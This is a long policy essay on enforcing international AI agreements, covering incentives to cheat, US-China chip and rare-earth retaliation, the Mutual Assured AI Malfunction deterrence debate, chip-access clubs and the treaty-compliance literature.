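The central difficulty for AI is that a breach may decide the future. In most agreements, a government that cares about the future has a reason to keep its word, but here the same concern gives it a reason to cheat, or at least to suspect that the other side will. A state that is ahead can do little to reassure its rival. Delaney points out in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that promises the United States makes before it gains a decisive lead would be hard to enforce afterwards, when other countries could no longer put pressure on it.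 He suggests that American AI models could have a built-in rule against helping to overthrow foreign governments, but doubts that the United States would accept such a strict constraint.

Early detection is the most useful reply. Suppose a round lasts a year, δ is 0.9, and the cheater enjoys its advantage for *k* years before the other side finds out and responds. Leaving permanent leads aside, cooperation holds if

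0.9^*k* ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*).

With a temptation of 5, the other side can take up to six years. With a temptation of 20, it can take one year but not two. Detection during the training run could prevent the lead altogether.

The parties could also proceed in small steps, for example by opening a few data centres at a time or lowering the cap in stages. If this cut the temptation at each stage from 20 to 5, the required discount factor would fall from 0.89 to 0.5. Small steps are a good way for states that distrust each other to start an agreement, but they offer less protection later, because a single large training run may bring most of the gain and nobody can divide it into harmless parts.

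Finally, a lead may not last. Hendrycks and Schmidt (2025) recall in *A Cold War Model for AI* that the American monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted only four years. In the model, if δ were 0.9, even a breach certain to bring a four-year lead would not be worthwhile at a temptation of 5, though it would be at 20.

The value of a lead also depends on what the other side can still do. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that even very advanced AI would not let a state safely disarm a well-prepared nuclear rival, because the state could not test such an attack beforehand and the rival could use decoys or keep its systems off any network. If he is right, no lead in AI would make China or the United States helpless. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic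 Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes building on this by making countries more resilient instead of racing for a lasting advantage.

But governments act on their own estimate of *q*, which may be far too high. Karl Mueller, in the same collection as Fearon, argues that a state may attack a rival's AI project because it fears a decisive lead, even if such a lead is technically impossible. Evidence that leads fade would therefore help an agreement only if both governments believed it.

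### Chips against rare earths

The United States and China have recently tested how much they can achieve by retaliating against each other, although over trade rather than AI limits. American controls restrict China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them. China retaliates mainly through its control of minerals that electronics and weapons manufacturers need. According to Ekonomim's *Çin'den nadir toprak elementlerinin ihracatına ilişkin yeni karar*, China produces about 69% of the world's rare earths, a group of 17 metals, and processes about 85%.

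| Date | American step | Chinese step |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Wider controls on chip technology | Ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States |
| April 2025 | Tariffs on most trading partners | Export licences for seven rare earths |
| 29 September 2025 | Export controls extended to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies | |
| 9 October 2025 | | Much wider rare-earth controls |
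| October 2025, in reply | Threat of a 100% tariff and a ban on selling critical software | |
| November 2025 | New rule delayed for a year; threatened tariff held back | October controls and the 2024 ban suspended for about a year |

The American rule of September covered companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms. China replied with controls that would have required companies anywhere to get Beijing's permission to export goods in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of the value, according to Tom's Hardware's *China suspends rare-earth export control measures*. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed on a truce in South Korea about a month after the American rule appeared. The United States also cut its average tariff on Chinese goods from 57% to 47%, according to Antena 3's *China suspendă mai multe restricții în exportul de pământuri rare*.

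Retaliation stopped the newest measures on both sides but did not remove the older ones. China kept the licences it had introduced in April. Trump said after the truce that Nvidia's latest Blackwell chips would still not go to China. The two countries mostly went back to the restrictions of early September, and neither accepted a limit on its own technology. Tariffs were part of the same bargain, so it is hard to say how much of the outcome was due to the mineral restrictions alone.

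The truce has held so far, though on short extensions. In November 2026, China extended its suspension of the October controls until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*, and its suspension of the 2024 ban until 27 January. Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) notes that general licensing and a separate prohibition on exports to American military users continue. On 25 November, Washington announced plans for a new 20% tariff on China, and China said it reserved the right to respond.

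The episode is good evidence that each state can seriously harm the other within weeks. That ability should help an AI agreement deter small, visible breaches, such as a refusal to admit inspectors. But the episode is poor evidence of how well retaliation would work against a secret training run, because both governments published their restrictions and could suspend them at any time, whereas a state that has trained a forbidden model cannot give up what it has learned.

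Using this kind of leverage also gives the other side a reason to become less dependent. Western governments are paying for new mineral refineries, though Tom's Hardware's *China suspends ban on rare earth exports to the U.S* predicted that none would reach a useful scale within a year. Beijing had told its largest technology companies not to buy Nvidia's AI chips. Retaliation that works today may be much less effective by the time it is needed to enforce an AI agreement.

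### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

If a breach could bring a permanent lead, a rival would have to act before the violator's project succeeded. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) develops this idea as Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). A state should expect its rivals to sabotage any attempt to dominate the world through AI, and this expectation should deter it from trying.

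MAIM's name recalls mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack. MAIM instead relies on sabotage before the dangerous system exists. A worried government would start with spying and covert interference. It could then move to open cyberattacks, strikes on data centres or power plants, and eventually wider hostilities. Hendrycks and his co-authors think rivals would behave like this anyway. They want to make the situation more stable with clearer warnings, data centres far from cities, inspections and perhaps jointly controlled off-switches.

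Delaney breaks the argument into three premises, taking the case in which the United States is ahead:

1. China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. He puts the chance of this at about 70%.
2. If so, China carries out sabotage that delays American AI by at least six months. He puts this at about 60%.
3. If both are true, the United States backs down instead of risking a world war. He again says about 60%.

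Multiplying the three gives 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 25%. These are one researcher's judgements, but they illustrate how several plausible steps can combine into an unlikely outcome. The 25% is only the chance that MAIM slows AI development, and a stable arrangement that lasted for years would be even less likely.

### Whether the threat of sabotage would work

Critics doubt that rivals could agree on what should trigger an attack. Hendrycks's main example of a trigger is an "intelligence recursion", in which many AI systems do AI research without human help. David Abecassis replies in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* that companies automate research gradually, so there may be no clear moment to respond, and that a state that waited for full automation would have very little time left. He would draw the red line much earlier, at making advanced chips or concentrating them in data centres.

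Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answer in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that most projections have such a recursion taking months or years to produce superintelligence, and that vague red lines can still deter. The United States has never specified which cyberattacks on its infrastructure would bring a military response, yet nobody has shut down its power grid. The comparison is only partly convincing, because an attack on a power grid is a deliberate act that its planners can decide against, while AI companies automate a little more of their research all the time.

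Rivals may also misjudge each other's progress. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) gives the example of the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose R1 model surprised American officials in January 2025 partly because better algorithms had reduced the hardware it needed. A government that watches mainly chips and data centres could miss such an advance. It could also mistake a new cloud computing programme for a bid for dominance and attack without cause. Each side would know the other might make this mistake, which gives both a reason to strike first.

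Hendrycks and Khoja agree that these dangers are real but say the race for superintelligence creates them with or without MAIM. They argue that a known series of warnings and small interventions would make a sudden attack less likely. That is plausible if both governments recognise the first act of sabotage as a warning, but they might not, particularly when covert sabotage resembles an accident or ordinary spying.

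Critics also argue that sabotage may only delay a project. Abecassis notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached, and that AI developers can restart training from a saved copy. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) likewise predicts that deterrence would slow AI development, not end it. It also warns that if projects became resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, missile strikes would be the only remaining threat.

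Hendrycks and Khoja quote a related objection from *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), that a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it might as well continue and hope to succeed. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a determined state would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow its research and reveal its intentions. MAIM could then provide some years in which to build a better system. This is a reasonable defence of MAIM as a way to cause delay, but it implies that the threat may not stop a state willing to spend that much.

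They compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. That case suggests a drawback they don't discuss, since inspectors lost access to the bombed sites. Iran also could not do comparable damage to the United States, whereas China can. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr prefers mutual restraint, assurance and resilience to threats of preventive war.

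### Sabotage and sovereignty

MAIM leaves all authority with states, since it needs no world agency and each government decides what threatens it. But Vattelian sovereignty is meant to exclude attacks on a data centre in another country without that country's consent. The UN Charter forbids the threat or use of force except in self-defence against an armed attack or with the Security Council's approval. Nor could a state justify such an attack as a countermeasure, since countermeasures may not involve force. The law is less clear on a cyberattack that destroys nothing, although President Xi's 2015 principles reject online activity that harms another country's national security.

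Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a bid for total dominance is coercive and could count as an act of war, which would make sabotaging it self-defence. They expect international norms to change as governments come to understand the danger. At present, few governments would accept that training a model is an armed attack. Any government that did would give its rivals a justification for bombing its own data centres.

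The design also depends on states remaining vulnerable. Delaney suggests that people who want MAIM to work should oppose the highest level of cybersecurity for AI projects, so that rivals can monitor them and interfere without using missiles. Criminals could then steal dangerous models more easily. Countries that cannot carry out sabotage would get no leverage from the arrangement, even if an American or Chinese company's data centre on their territory became a target. Threats would also come from states that are not equals in AI. Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason than China to attack, because it has little hope of competing.

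If the United States and China agreed in a treaty that certain breaches allowed the other side to switch off certain chips, doing so would not violate sovereignty, because both had consented. Hendrycks and Khoja hope deterrence will lead to enforceable agreements of this kind, and say deterrence could put pressure on reluctant states. But the Vienna Convention makes a treaty void if a state obtained it by an unlawful threat or use of force. If China signed because the United States had threatened to bomb its data centres, a later Chinese government would have a legal argument that the treaty was never binding.

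## Trade and chip access as enforcement

A threat to withhold computer chips does not make a treaty void, as an unlawful threat of force would. States that want to enforce an AI agreement without sabotage can therefore use trade, by forming a club that gives its members something valuable that outsiders don't get. Each state decides for itself whether to join, but it loses a lot by refusing. The ozone treaty's import bans worked this way, and so would the certification scheme proposed by Trager and colleagues.

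### How large a penalty a club needs

In *Climate Clubs*, the economist William Nordhaus (2015) gives four conditions for a successful club: members share a benefit, each gains more than it pays in dues, they can exclude or penalise outsiders at little cost to themselves, and no member wants to leave. Climate agreements usually fail because a country benefits from other countries' emission cuts whether or not it makes any itself.

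In Nordhaus's proposed club, each member sets a minimum price on carbon dioxide emissions and chooses whether to use a tax or a permit market. Members also charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. Nordhaus tested 44 versions of the club, with four carbon prices and tariffs from 0% to 10%, in a model of 15 world regions. In the model, each region joins only if it expects to gain.

He gives the example of the United States deciding whether to join when all other rich countries have joined and the carbon price is $25 a ton. The figures are in billions of dollars a year.

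| Tariff on outsiders | Result if the US joins | Result if it stays out | Gain from joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1.2 | 7.0 | −8.2 |
| 4% | 35.5 | −8.6 | 44.1 |

Most of the change comes from tariffs. As a member, the United States gains $36.7 billion by taxing imports from the remaining outsiders, and as an outsider it loses $15.6 billion to other countries' tariffs.

No region joins the climate club without a tariff on outsiders. At carbon prices of $12.50 or $25, a tariff of about 2% is enough to make every region join. At $50, it takes a tariff of about 5% to achieve over 90% of the possible gains, and at $100 some regions stay out even with a 10% tariff. This is because the cost of cutting emissions rises steeply with the size of the cut, while a given tariff costs an outsider the same however much the club demands. An AI club would have the same problem. Losing access to chips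 might persuade a state to accept safety tests that its companies mostly run already, but might not persuade it to stop training its best models.

Nordhaus assumes that the treaty would forbid outsiders to retaliate, and he warns that the club could damage the world trading system. Later studies allow for retaliation. Hagen and Schneider, in *Trade sanctions can harm cooperation on climate protection*, report that if outsiders retaliate, sanctions help only when the club is already large, and that a climate club needs both Europe and the United States. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour (2025), in *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?*, are more optimistic. They choose the highest carbon price that every country would accept to avoid the penalties. If the European Union and the United States start the club, that price is $53 a ton and global emissions fall by 18.6%. If China is also a founder,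 the price rises to $89 and the cut to 28%, about two-thirds of what an ideal worldwide carbon tax would achieve. The result depends heavily on who founds the club, which is a problem for proposals to start an AI club without China.

### Chips for Peace

The best-known AI club is the one that O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, proposes for the United States and its democratic allies. It would be open to most states that accept three commitments:

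1. Safety regulation. Each member makes frontier AI developers on its territory meet common standards, limited to preventing global catastrophes.
2. Benefit-sharing. The states that gain most from AI help others benefit from it, through cheaper access to models, computing capacity, training or cash.
3. Non-proliferation. Members keep high-risk systems from non-members by protecting model parameters against theft and controlling exports of chips and large amounts of cloud computing.

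As in the certification scheme, members would write common standards into their own law, and outside experts would check each state's compliance. A state that failed would risk expulsion, which would cut it off from frontier chips and software. O'Keefe thinks a body that regulated companies directly is not feasible for now because states will be "quite jealous of their sovereignty over their domestic AI industries".

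*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes a similar plan, a Secure Chips Agreement under which a state could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its regulation of frontier AI.

Withholding chips has an advantage over tariffs because it limits what the violator can train as well as imposing a cost. But it affects only future deliveries. Suppose a member has 100,000 H100 chips when the others expel it. Running at half capacity, those chips could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 23 days, long before a lack of new chips mattered. Suppliers could act faster if they rented out computing time instead of selling the chips.

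This makes the second commitment risky for the suppliers. As O'Keefe notes, a state that broke the agreement could keep the chips and models it had received. He also concedes that the plan, like certification, is weaker against lenient regulators and state laboratories. The other members could in principle expel the United States, but they would then have to withhold TSMC's and ASML's products from the country that designs most of the chips.

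### The nuclear suppliers and India

The Nuclear Suppliers Group has tried something similar since the 1970s. Seven states formed it after India's 1974 nuclear test, and it now has 48 members. Members agree on export guidelines by consensus and apply them through their own laws, without a treaty. Since 1992 they have required most buyers without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear activities. A member that refuses to sell certain goods also tells the others, so that they don't make the sale instead.

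In September 2008, at American urging, the group exempted India from the rule on safeguards. India agreed to place its civilian reactors under inspection and reaffirmed its voluntary halt to nuclear testing, but it kept its weapons and its uninspected military reactors and stayed outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Supporters could point out that inspectors gained access to more Indian reactors. Critics replied that India had obtained the main commercial benefit of the treaty without giving up the bomb. Pakistan wanted the same terms and didn't get them, although China sold it more reactors, arguing that an older deal covered them. China has since blocked India's application to join the group.

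The group's record is moderately encouraging for chip controls. Its guidelines made it harder for most states to buy a complete nuclear fuel cycle, though the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan still built a smuggling network that supplied Libya, Iran and North Korea. The Indian exemption is a more direct warning that suppliers are tempted to relax their rules for a large market or a useful ally. Each exemption makes it harder to convince other buyers that the rules are about safety. The temptation would be greater with AI chips because most industries can use them.

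### Who controls the supply

| Link in the chain | Main suppliers | Chinese alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Design of AI chips | Nvidia and AMD (United States) | Huawei and others |
| Manufacture | TSMC (Taiwan) | SMIC, with older machines |
| Most advanced lithography machines | ASML (Netherlands) | None in commercial production |
| High-speed memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) | Chinese makers, some way behind |

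O'Keefe put TSMC's share of advanced AI chips at 90% in 2024 and described ASML as the only company able to make the extreme ultraviolet machines that print them. That gives a few governments a lot of power, but none of them can use it alone. The US government could stop Nvidia's sales, but it needs the Dutch government to stop ASML's.

China is trying to end its dependence on foreign AI chips and chipmaking equipment. American officials estimated in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, and press reports a few months later said it planned to make about 600,000 of its leading chip in 2026. Each is less powerful than Nvidia's best. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine, which was expected to produce working chips between 2028 and 2030. If that forecast is roughly right, a club that relies on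 the threat of cutting China off has only a few years to use it.

Smuggling weakens the controls further. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Suppliers can't enforce a limit well with this much uncertainty about how many chips have gone missing.

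Open-weight models also make exclusion less damaging. Chinese companies publish many of the strongest ones. A model with 400 billion parameters, stored at four bits each, takes up 200 gigabytes and fits in the memory of two Nvidia H200 chips. A state cut off from new chips could therefore still use quite capable AI in its hospitals and ministries. It would have much more trouble training a frontier model or serving tens of millions of users.

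Excluding a buyer also costs some suppliers more than others. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that new American rules in November 2026 could reduce Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44–62 billion the following year, but the company's interim chief executive said its order backlog meant total sales would not be affected, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). ASML expects to earn about 20% of its 2026 revenue in China, as Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, so the Dutch government would be asking its most valuable company to make a larger sacrifice than Nvidia's.

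### What Washington does with this leverage

The United States barred most sales of advanced AI chips to China in 2022. President Trump partly reversed this in December 2025, announcing that Nvidia could sell the H200, an older but still powerful chip, to approved Chinese customers. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions, none of which concerned how the buyer or China regulated dangerous AI. Sales could not reduce the supply for American customers or exceed half the volume shipped to them. Buyers had to screen their own customers, a US laboratory had to test the chips, and the chips faced a 25% tariff as they passed through the United States.

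A club that checked safety standards would need a more independent licensing office than the U.S. Commerce Department's. The department cleared nearly 880,000 chips for sale, more than 30% of them for firms on a Pentagon list of companies linked to China's military, according to Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants*. One approved buyer, New Matrix, had an empty building at its listed address when The New York Times visited (Cybernews' *An empty building in China just got approved to buy Nvidia chips*). The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported that the official in charge of export controls had pressed his staff to approve sales faster.

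Beijing then kept most of the chips out, evidently valuing its own chip industry more than the computing power they offered. It issued its own import licences case by case, and Chinese companies had to keep most of their American-licensed allowance outside the mainland, as James (2026) describes in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in November, when Nvidia said it had stopped shipping them but gave no reason. Linked together and running at half capacity, they could have completed a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in about four days.

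On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department extended its controls to remote use of chips. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives a Chinese-headquartered company access to computing power above a set threshold. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at about 750 H100s. At half capacity, that many chips would need a month to reach 10²⁴ FLOP but more than eight years to reach 10²⁶. The rule also covers chips already installed abroad if their owner later starts to serve such a customer, so suppliers keep some control after a sale.

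The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient is an American-owned company that files monthly reports. When reviewing applications, officials will consider American security and foreign policy, the quality of the destination country's export controls and its cooperation on enforcement. A country could therefore improve its chances by stopping smugglers, but not by requiring safety tests.

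The rule also repealed the Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration had published in January 2025 and nobody had enforced. The Diffusion Rule divided the world into close allies with almost no restrictions, countries under arms embargoes with no access, and a large group in between (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). It would have treated countries more predictably, but it too sorted them mainly by their relationship with the United States.

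Pax Silica, a supply-chain group that the US State Department launched in December 2025, is closer in form to a club. Its declaration commits members to cooperate on minerals, chips, energy and data centres and to reduce their dependence on suppliers that might coerce them. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain, Israel and Australia were among the first to sign, and Qatar, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and India followed in early 2026. Members don't have to regulate frontier AI. Membership doesn't guarantee supplies either, since Singapore still needs licences under the November rule.

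In June 2026 the US government also restricted foreign access to models made by Anthropic. A company can stop serving a model within hours, while a chip shortage takes much longer to have an effect. Fear of misuse is a plausible reason for such a restriction, but if it applies to users because they are foreign, their governments can't get it lifted by changing anything at home.

By early December 2026, leaders of both houses of Congress had approved three more controls for the annual defence bill, according to Eastland, but these were not yet law.

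| Bill | What it would do | Possible use in an AI agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Chip Security Act | Require a way to check where exported AI chips are | Would help find smuggled chips |
| AI Overwatch Act | Give Congress more control over exports of advanced chips | Would make access harder for a president to promise |
| Match Act | Press allies to stop selling chipmaking machines to China | Would prolong the suppliers' lead |

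Under the Chip Security Act, the Commerce Department could choose among inspections, company statements and chips that signal their location. The American chip industry's association called the requirements "potentially infeasible", but Representative Bill Foster says Nvidia staff told him privately that the company could meet them (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), Laiba Rehman notes that the March version of the bill refers to "periodic" audits, which would let an owner move chips back before the auditors arrived. She has no legal training, but her point is sound, and surprise visits would fix the problem. Even reliable location data would show only where a chip was, not what it was computing. The data would also go to the US government, so an international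 club would need an agreement to share it.

Using chip access as enforcement also affects the sovereignty of supplier countries, as the Match Act shows. The act would affect companies such as ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan (Shepardson, Morgan and Rozen, 2026, *US lawmakers criticize Nvidia decision to reinstate Huang as CEO*). If the Netherlands and Japan restricted exports because Washington would otherwise penalise their companies, they would have little reason to continue once the pressure eased. Measures like the Match Act show why smaller supplier countries would want the procedures in O'Keefe's plan to restrain powerful members from acting alone.

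Under all these measures, access depends on alliances, trade and rivalry with China. They are still useful to a safety club, which would need the licences, customer checks and chip tracking that the United States is building. But the United States would have to check whether a customer's country enforces the agreed limits, instead of whether the customer is Chinese, and would have to enforce those limits itself.

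### A small importer

Suppose a country with no chip industry wants 20,000 chips for a national data centre. A club could easily make refusing its terms worse for the country than accepting them, because the country has no other comparable supplier. It probably doesn't plan to train a frontier model either, so it would lose little by accepting safety rules and reporting what its data centres did. Malaysia's response hints at how such a country might behave. Around the time of the November rule, its trade minister said that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. American pressure was probably one reason, though no published evidence proves it.

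The arrangement does well on cost and reasonably well on detection. It would modestly improve coverage by stopping foreign companies from using the country to escape limits at home. Its main weakness is durability, because the supplier can change its policy. Between January 2025 and November 2026, the United States published a worldwide system of chip controls, announced that it wouldn't enforce it, opened sales to China and then imposed licence requirements on five new countries. An importer that passed a safety law in exchange for chips could still lose access to them.

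### A Gulf state courted by both sides

The UAE has money, cheap energy and offers from both American and Chinese companies. Its leading AI company, G42, removed Chinese equipment to win a partnership with Microsoft, and in November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised it to buy advanced chips equivalent to up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s, subject to security and reporting conditions. So conditional access has already changed a Gulf company's behaviour, at least on ties with China.

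A second supplier weakens the threat. If, hypothetically, American chips are worth 100 to the state and the best Chinese substitute is worth 60, expulsion deprives it of only 40. The penalty shrinks as Chinese chips improve. The United States also has something to lose, because cutting off the UAE would harm American companies once they have built large data centres in Abu Dhabi. For a small violation, the UAE could expect a warning or a negotiated exception like India's.

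The state could still be a reliable member of a safety club if the conditions were modest. It would gain little by refusing them unless it wanted a frontier programme of its own. If China joined the club as a supplier, the state could no longer play one side against the other, and the penalty in the example would return to 100.

### China

The design currently fails for China. China already lacks the best American chips and is turning away many of those it may buy, so a threat to withhold them adds little. The restrictions also give China no reason to comply, because no safety promise would lift them. Even if China capped its training and admitted inspectors, the American rules would still restrict sales to it, because they apply to any company headquartered there. China's commerce ministry responded to the November rule by promising countermeasures to protect "national sovereignty", according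 to The Vanguard USA.

An agreement could offer China chips in stages in return for verified limits. This would be an incentive only if China wanted the chips, and Beijing would fear becoming dependent on a supplier that could cut it off again. The United States would be strengthening a rival in the hope that inspections worked. If the AI Overwatch Act passes, Congress could also obstruct the offer, which would make an American promise of chips less believable.

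China could instead join as a founder and help write the conditions and enforce them on others. It could contribute rare earths, which it has already used in retaliation, and its growing output of chips. O'Keefe accepts that China's success in building its own chip industry would seriously weaken his plan unless China were admitted. Even with China as a founder, it and the United States would keep to the limits mainly in return for each other's compliance, and the club would mainly serve to enforce the limits on other countries.

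### Whether conditional access is coercion

Critics object that a club only looks voluntary. A poor country has little choice if refusing foreign safety rules means going without advanced computing, and the rich countries that set the terms also own the supply. Many developing states take this view of trade pressure generally. At the 1969 Vienna conference on the law of treaties, a group of them wanted treaties obtained by economic pressure to be void, like those obtained by force. Western states resisted, and the conference settled for a separate declaration condemning such pressure. China made a similar argument in its 2023 initiative on AI.

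Defenders reply that no state has a right to another's chips. They argue that a buyer can decline a conditional offer and be no worse off. International law gives them some support. In 1986 the International Court of Justice found that the American trade embargo on Nicaragua did not breach the customary rule of non-intervention, although the embargo did violate a trade treaty between the two countries.

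Attaching conditions to chip sales puts less pressure on new buyers than on existing ones. A country that has never bought AI chips loses nothing when a supplier offers them with conditions. But a country whose hospitals, banks and public services already depend on a supplier's chips and models would lose access to them if it refused conditions the supplier added later. The threat to expel a member from a club of countries is meant to impose the same kind of loss, so the club can't enforce its limits without putting some pressure on its members.

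That pressure is easier to reconcile with sovereignty if states agree to it in advance. The club could publish its conditions before anyone buys, apply them to suppliers as well as customers, and give importers a vote on changes and a hearing before expulsion. A state that joined on those terms would have consented to the penalty. Current American controls offer importers none of these protections, and other governments have good reason to see them as pressure from a rival or an unpredictable ally.

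## Whether such designs have restrained states in other fields

States usually keep the treaties they sign, and supporters of treaties without strong enforcement can cite this record. But Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, caution that governments may comply well because they chose rules that were easy to keep. They offer the analogy of a school official who attends concerts in two districts, one of which has cut rehearsals by 75%. Both orchestras make few mistakes, so she concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money, but the orchestra that rehearses less may have switched to easier music.

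The equivalent of musical difficulty is a treaty's depth, or how far it makes states depart from what they would have done anyway. Participation is how many of the relevant states join. The case against treaties without enforcement runs as follows:

1. High compliance may show only that treaties require little.
2. The deeper a treaty is, the more a state gains by cheating, so deep cooperation needs heavier penalties.
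3. States that refuse to accept penalties will therefore sign shallow treaties or break deep ones.

If this is right, every party could fully comply with an AI agreement that had no penalties while frontier training continued much as before.

A simple model shows why depth requires heavier penalties. Suppose a treaty of depth *x* brings each state a benefit of *vx* in every round, and a state that cheats once gains *kx*². If the other side then suspends the treaty for *n* rounds, cheating doesn't pay as long as *n* × *vx* is at least *kx*², or

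*n* ≥ *kx*/*v*.

A treaty twice as deep needs a punishment twice as long. Governments also care less about later rounds, so even permanent suspension deters cheating only up to a certain depth. In Downs and colleagues' more detailed example, two states begin with tariffs of 100% and value the next round at 95% of the present one. Cutting tariffs by 5% requires the threat of a two-round punishment. Even the threat of permanent suspension cannot support a cut of more than about 37%.

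Downs and colleagues suspect that the most effective enforcement is decentralised, with states acting through their own laws or linking one issue to another, so their argument doesn't depend on a world authority. It therefore weakens the case for declarations and dialogues much more than the case for a treaty between rivals who can retaliate.

### How deep the successful treaties were

Early nuclear arms control fits the criticism well. The 1972 interim agreement on strategic arms froze the number of American and Soviet launchers for land-based missiles when the United States was building none. SALT II, signed in 1979, would have let the number of nuclear weapons rise by 50–70%. Downs and colleagues also cite research suggesting that polluters were already willing to make the Montreal Protocol's first cuts. The later phase-outs of ozone-depleting chemicals went much further, but by then the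 protocol's trade bans were in force, which supports the second premise.

Trade rules became stricter and easier to enforce at the same time. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, an accused state could block a ruling against it, and members used authorised sanctions only once. The World Trade Organization, which replaced that system in 1995, made approval of retaliation automatic unless every member objected. Downs and colleagues believe governments would not have accepted the deeper commitments without stronger enforcement. But in December 2019 the organisation's appeals body became unable to hear new cases because the United States, once the main supporter of strong enforcement, had blocked the appointment of judges.

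Oil tankers provide the best before-and-after comparison. From 1954 a treaty limited how much oil ships could discharge at sea, where almost nobody was watching, and discharges were three to thirty times the legal limit. In 1978 governments agreed to require separate tanks for ballast water, so that it no longer mixed with oil, and compliance became almost perfect. Inspectors could check for the tanks in port, and port authorities could detain a ship that lacked the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day.

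This is encouraging for proposals to regulate chips and data centres instead of the behaviour of models. But the comparison is weak in one respect, because separate tanks prevent most of the pollution by themselves, while a properly declared chip can still train a forbidden model.

The main counterexamples are the INF Treaty, the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe and the 1991 START treaty, which cut warheads by about 40%. All three required deep cuts, but none contained a penalty. Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviet system that would have built the weapons was disappearing, so the treaties may have changed less than it seems. That is plausible for START but less so for the INF Treaty, which the parties signed four years before the Soviet Union ended. A better explanation is that each side knew the other could rearm, which acted as an unwritten penalty.

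### The managerial reply

Chayes and Chayes (1993) argue in *On Compliance* that governments seldom violate agreements deliberately and that most apparent breaches have other causes.

One is ambiguity. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty required certain radars to be on the edge of a country's territory. The Soviet Union put some about 400 km from its border, which was arguably allowed, and later built one at Krasnoyarsk, about 700 km from the nearest border. Chayes and Chayes consider Krasnoyarsk the only alleged Soviet violation of arms control treaties that was not arguable.

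Some states also fail to comply because they lack the capacity. Any state, however poor, can refrain from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. But a state that promises to cut sulphur dioxide has to regulate power companies and drivers, which takes money, expertise and competent officials. Such social and economic changes also take time, so a state may miss its early targets without deciding to cheat.

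On this view, clearer rules, technical help and discussion do more good than sanctions, which are costly, hard to organise and of doubtful effect. Chayes and Chayes add that nobody can measure how often states comply with their treaties overall. They ask how to weigh Iraq's invasions of Iran and Kuwait against its unbroken respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia. This is a good objection to any confident claim about average compliance, including optimistic ones.

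Downs and colleagues respond with cases where neither confusion nor incapacity is a convincing excuse. Under the Washington Naval Treaty, two American aircraft carriers displaced nearly 36,000 tons when the limit was 33,000, and the Japanese cruiser *Atago* was 20% larger than announced.

Both accounts would probably apply to an AI agreement, but to different states. A small country that hosts foreign data centres may fail to supervise them because it has too few engineers, and technical help would improve its compliance more than a threat would. The United States and China have the engineers, and would have much more to gain by cheating. Ambiguous rules could cause disputes between any of the parties. If a company uses one large model to write training data for another, for example, the parties could disagree in good faith about whether the first model's computation counts towards the second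 model's cap.

### What 224 studies found

Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022), in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, reviewed 224 studies of treaties and statistically combined the results of 82. Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. One of the researchers told Nautilus that they had analysed 53 treaties and found no significant effect in the intended direction for treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian law, maritime affairs or security.

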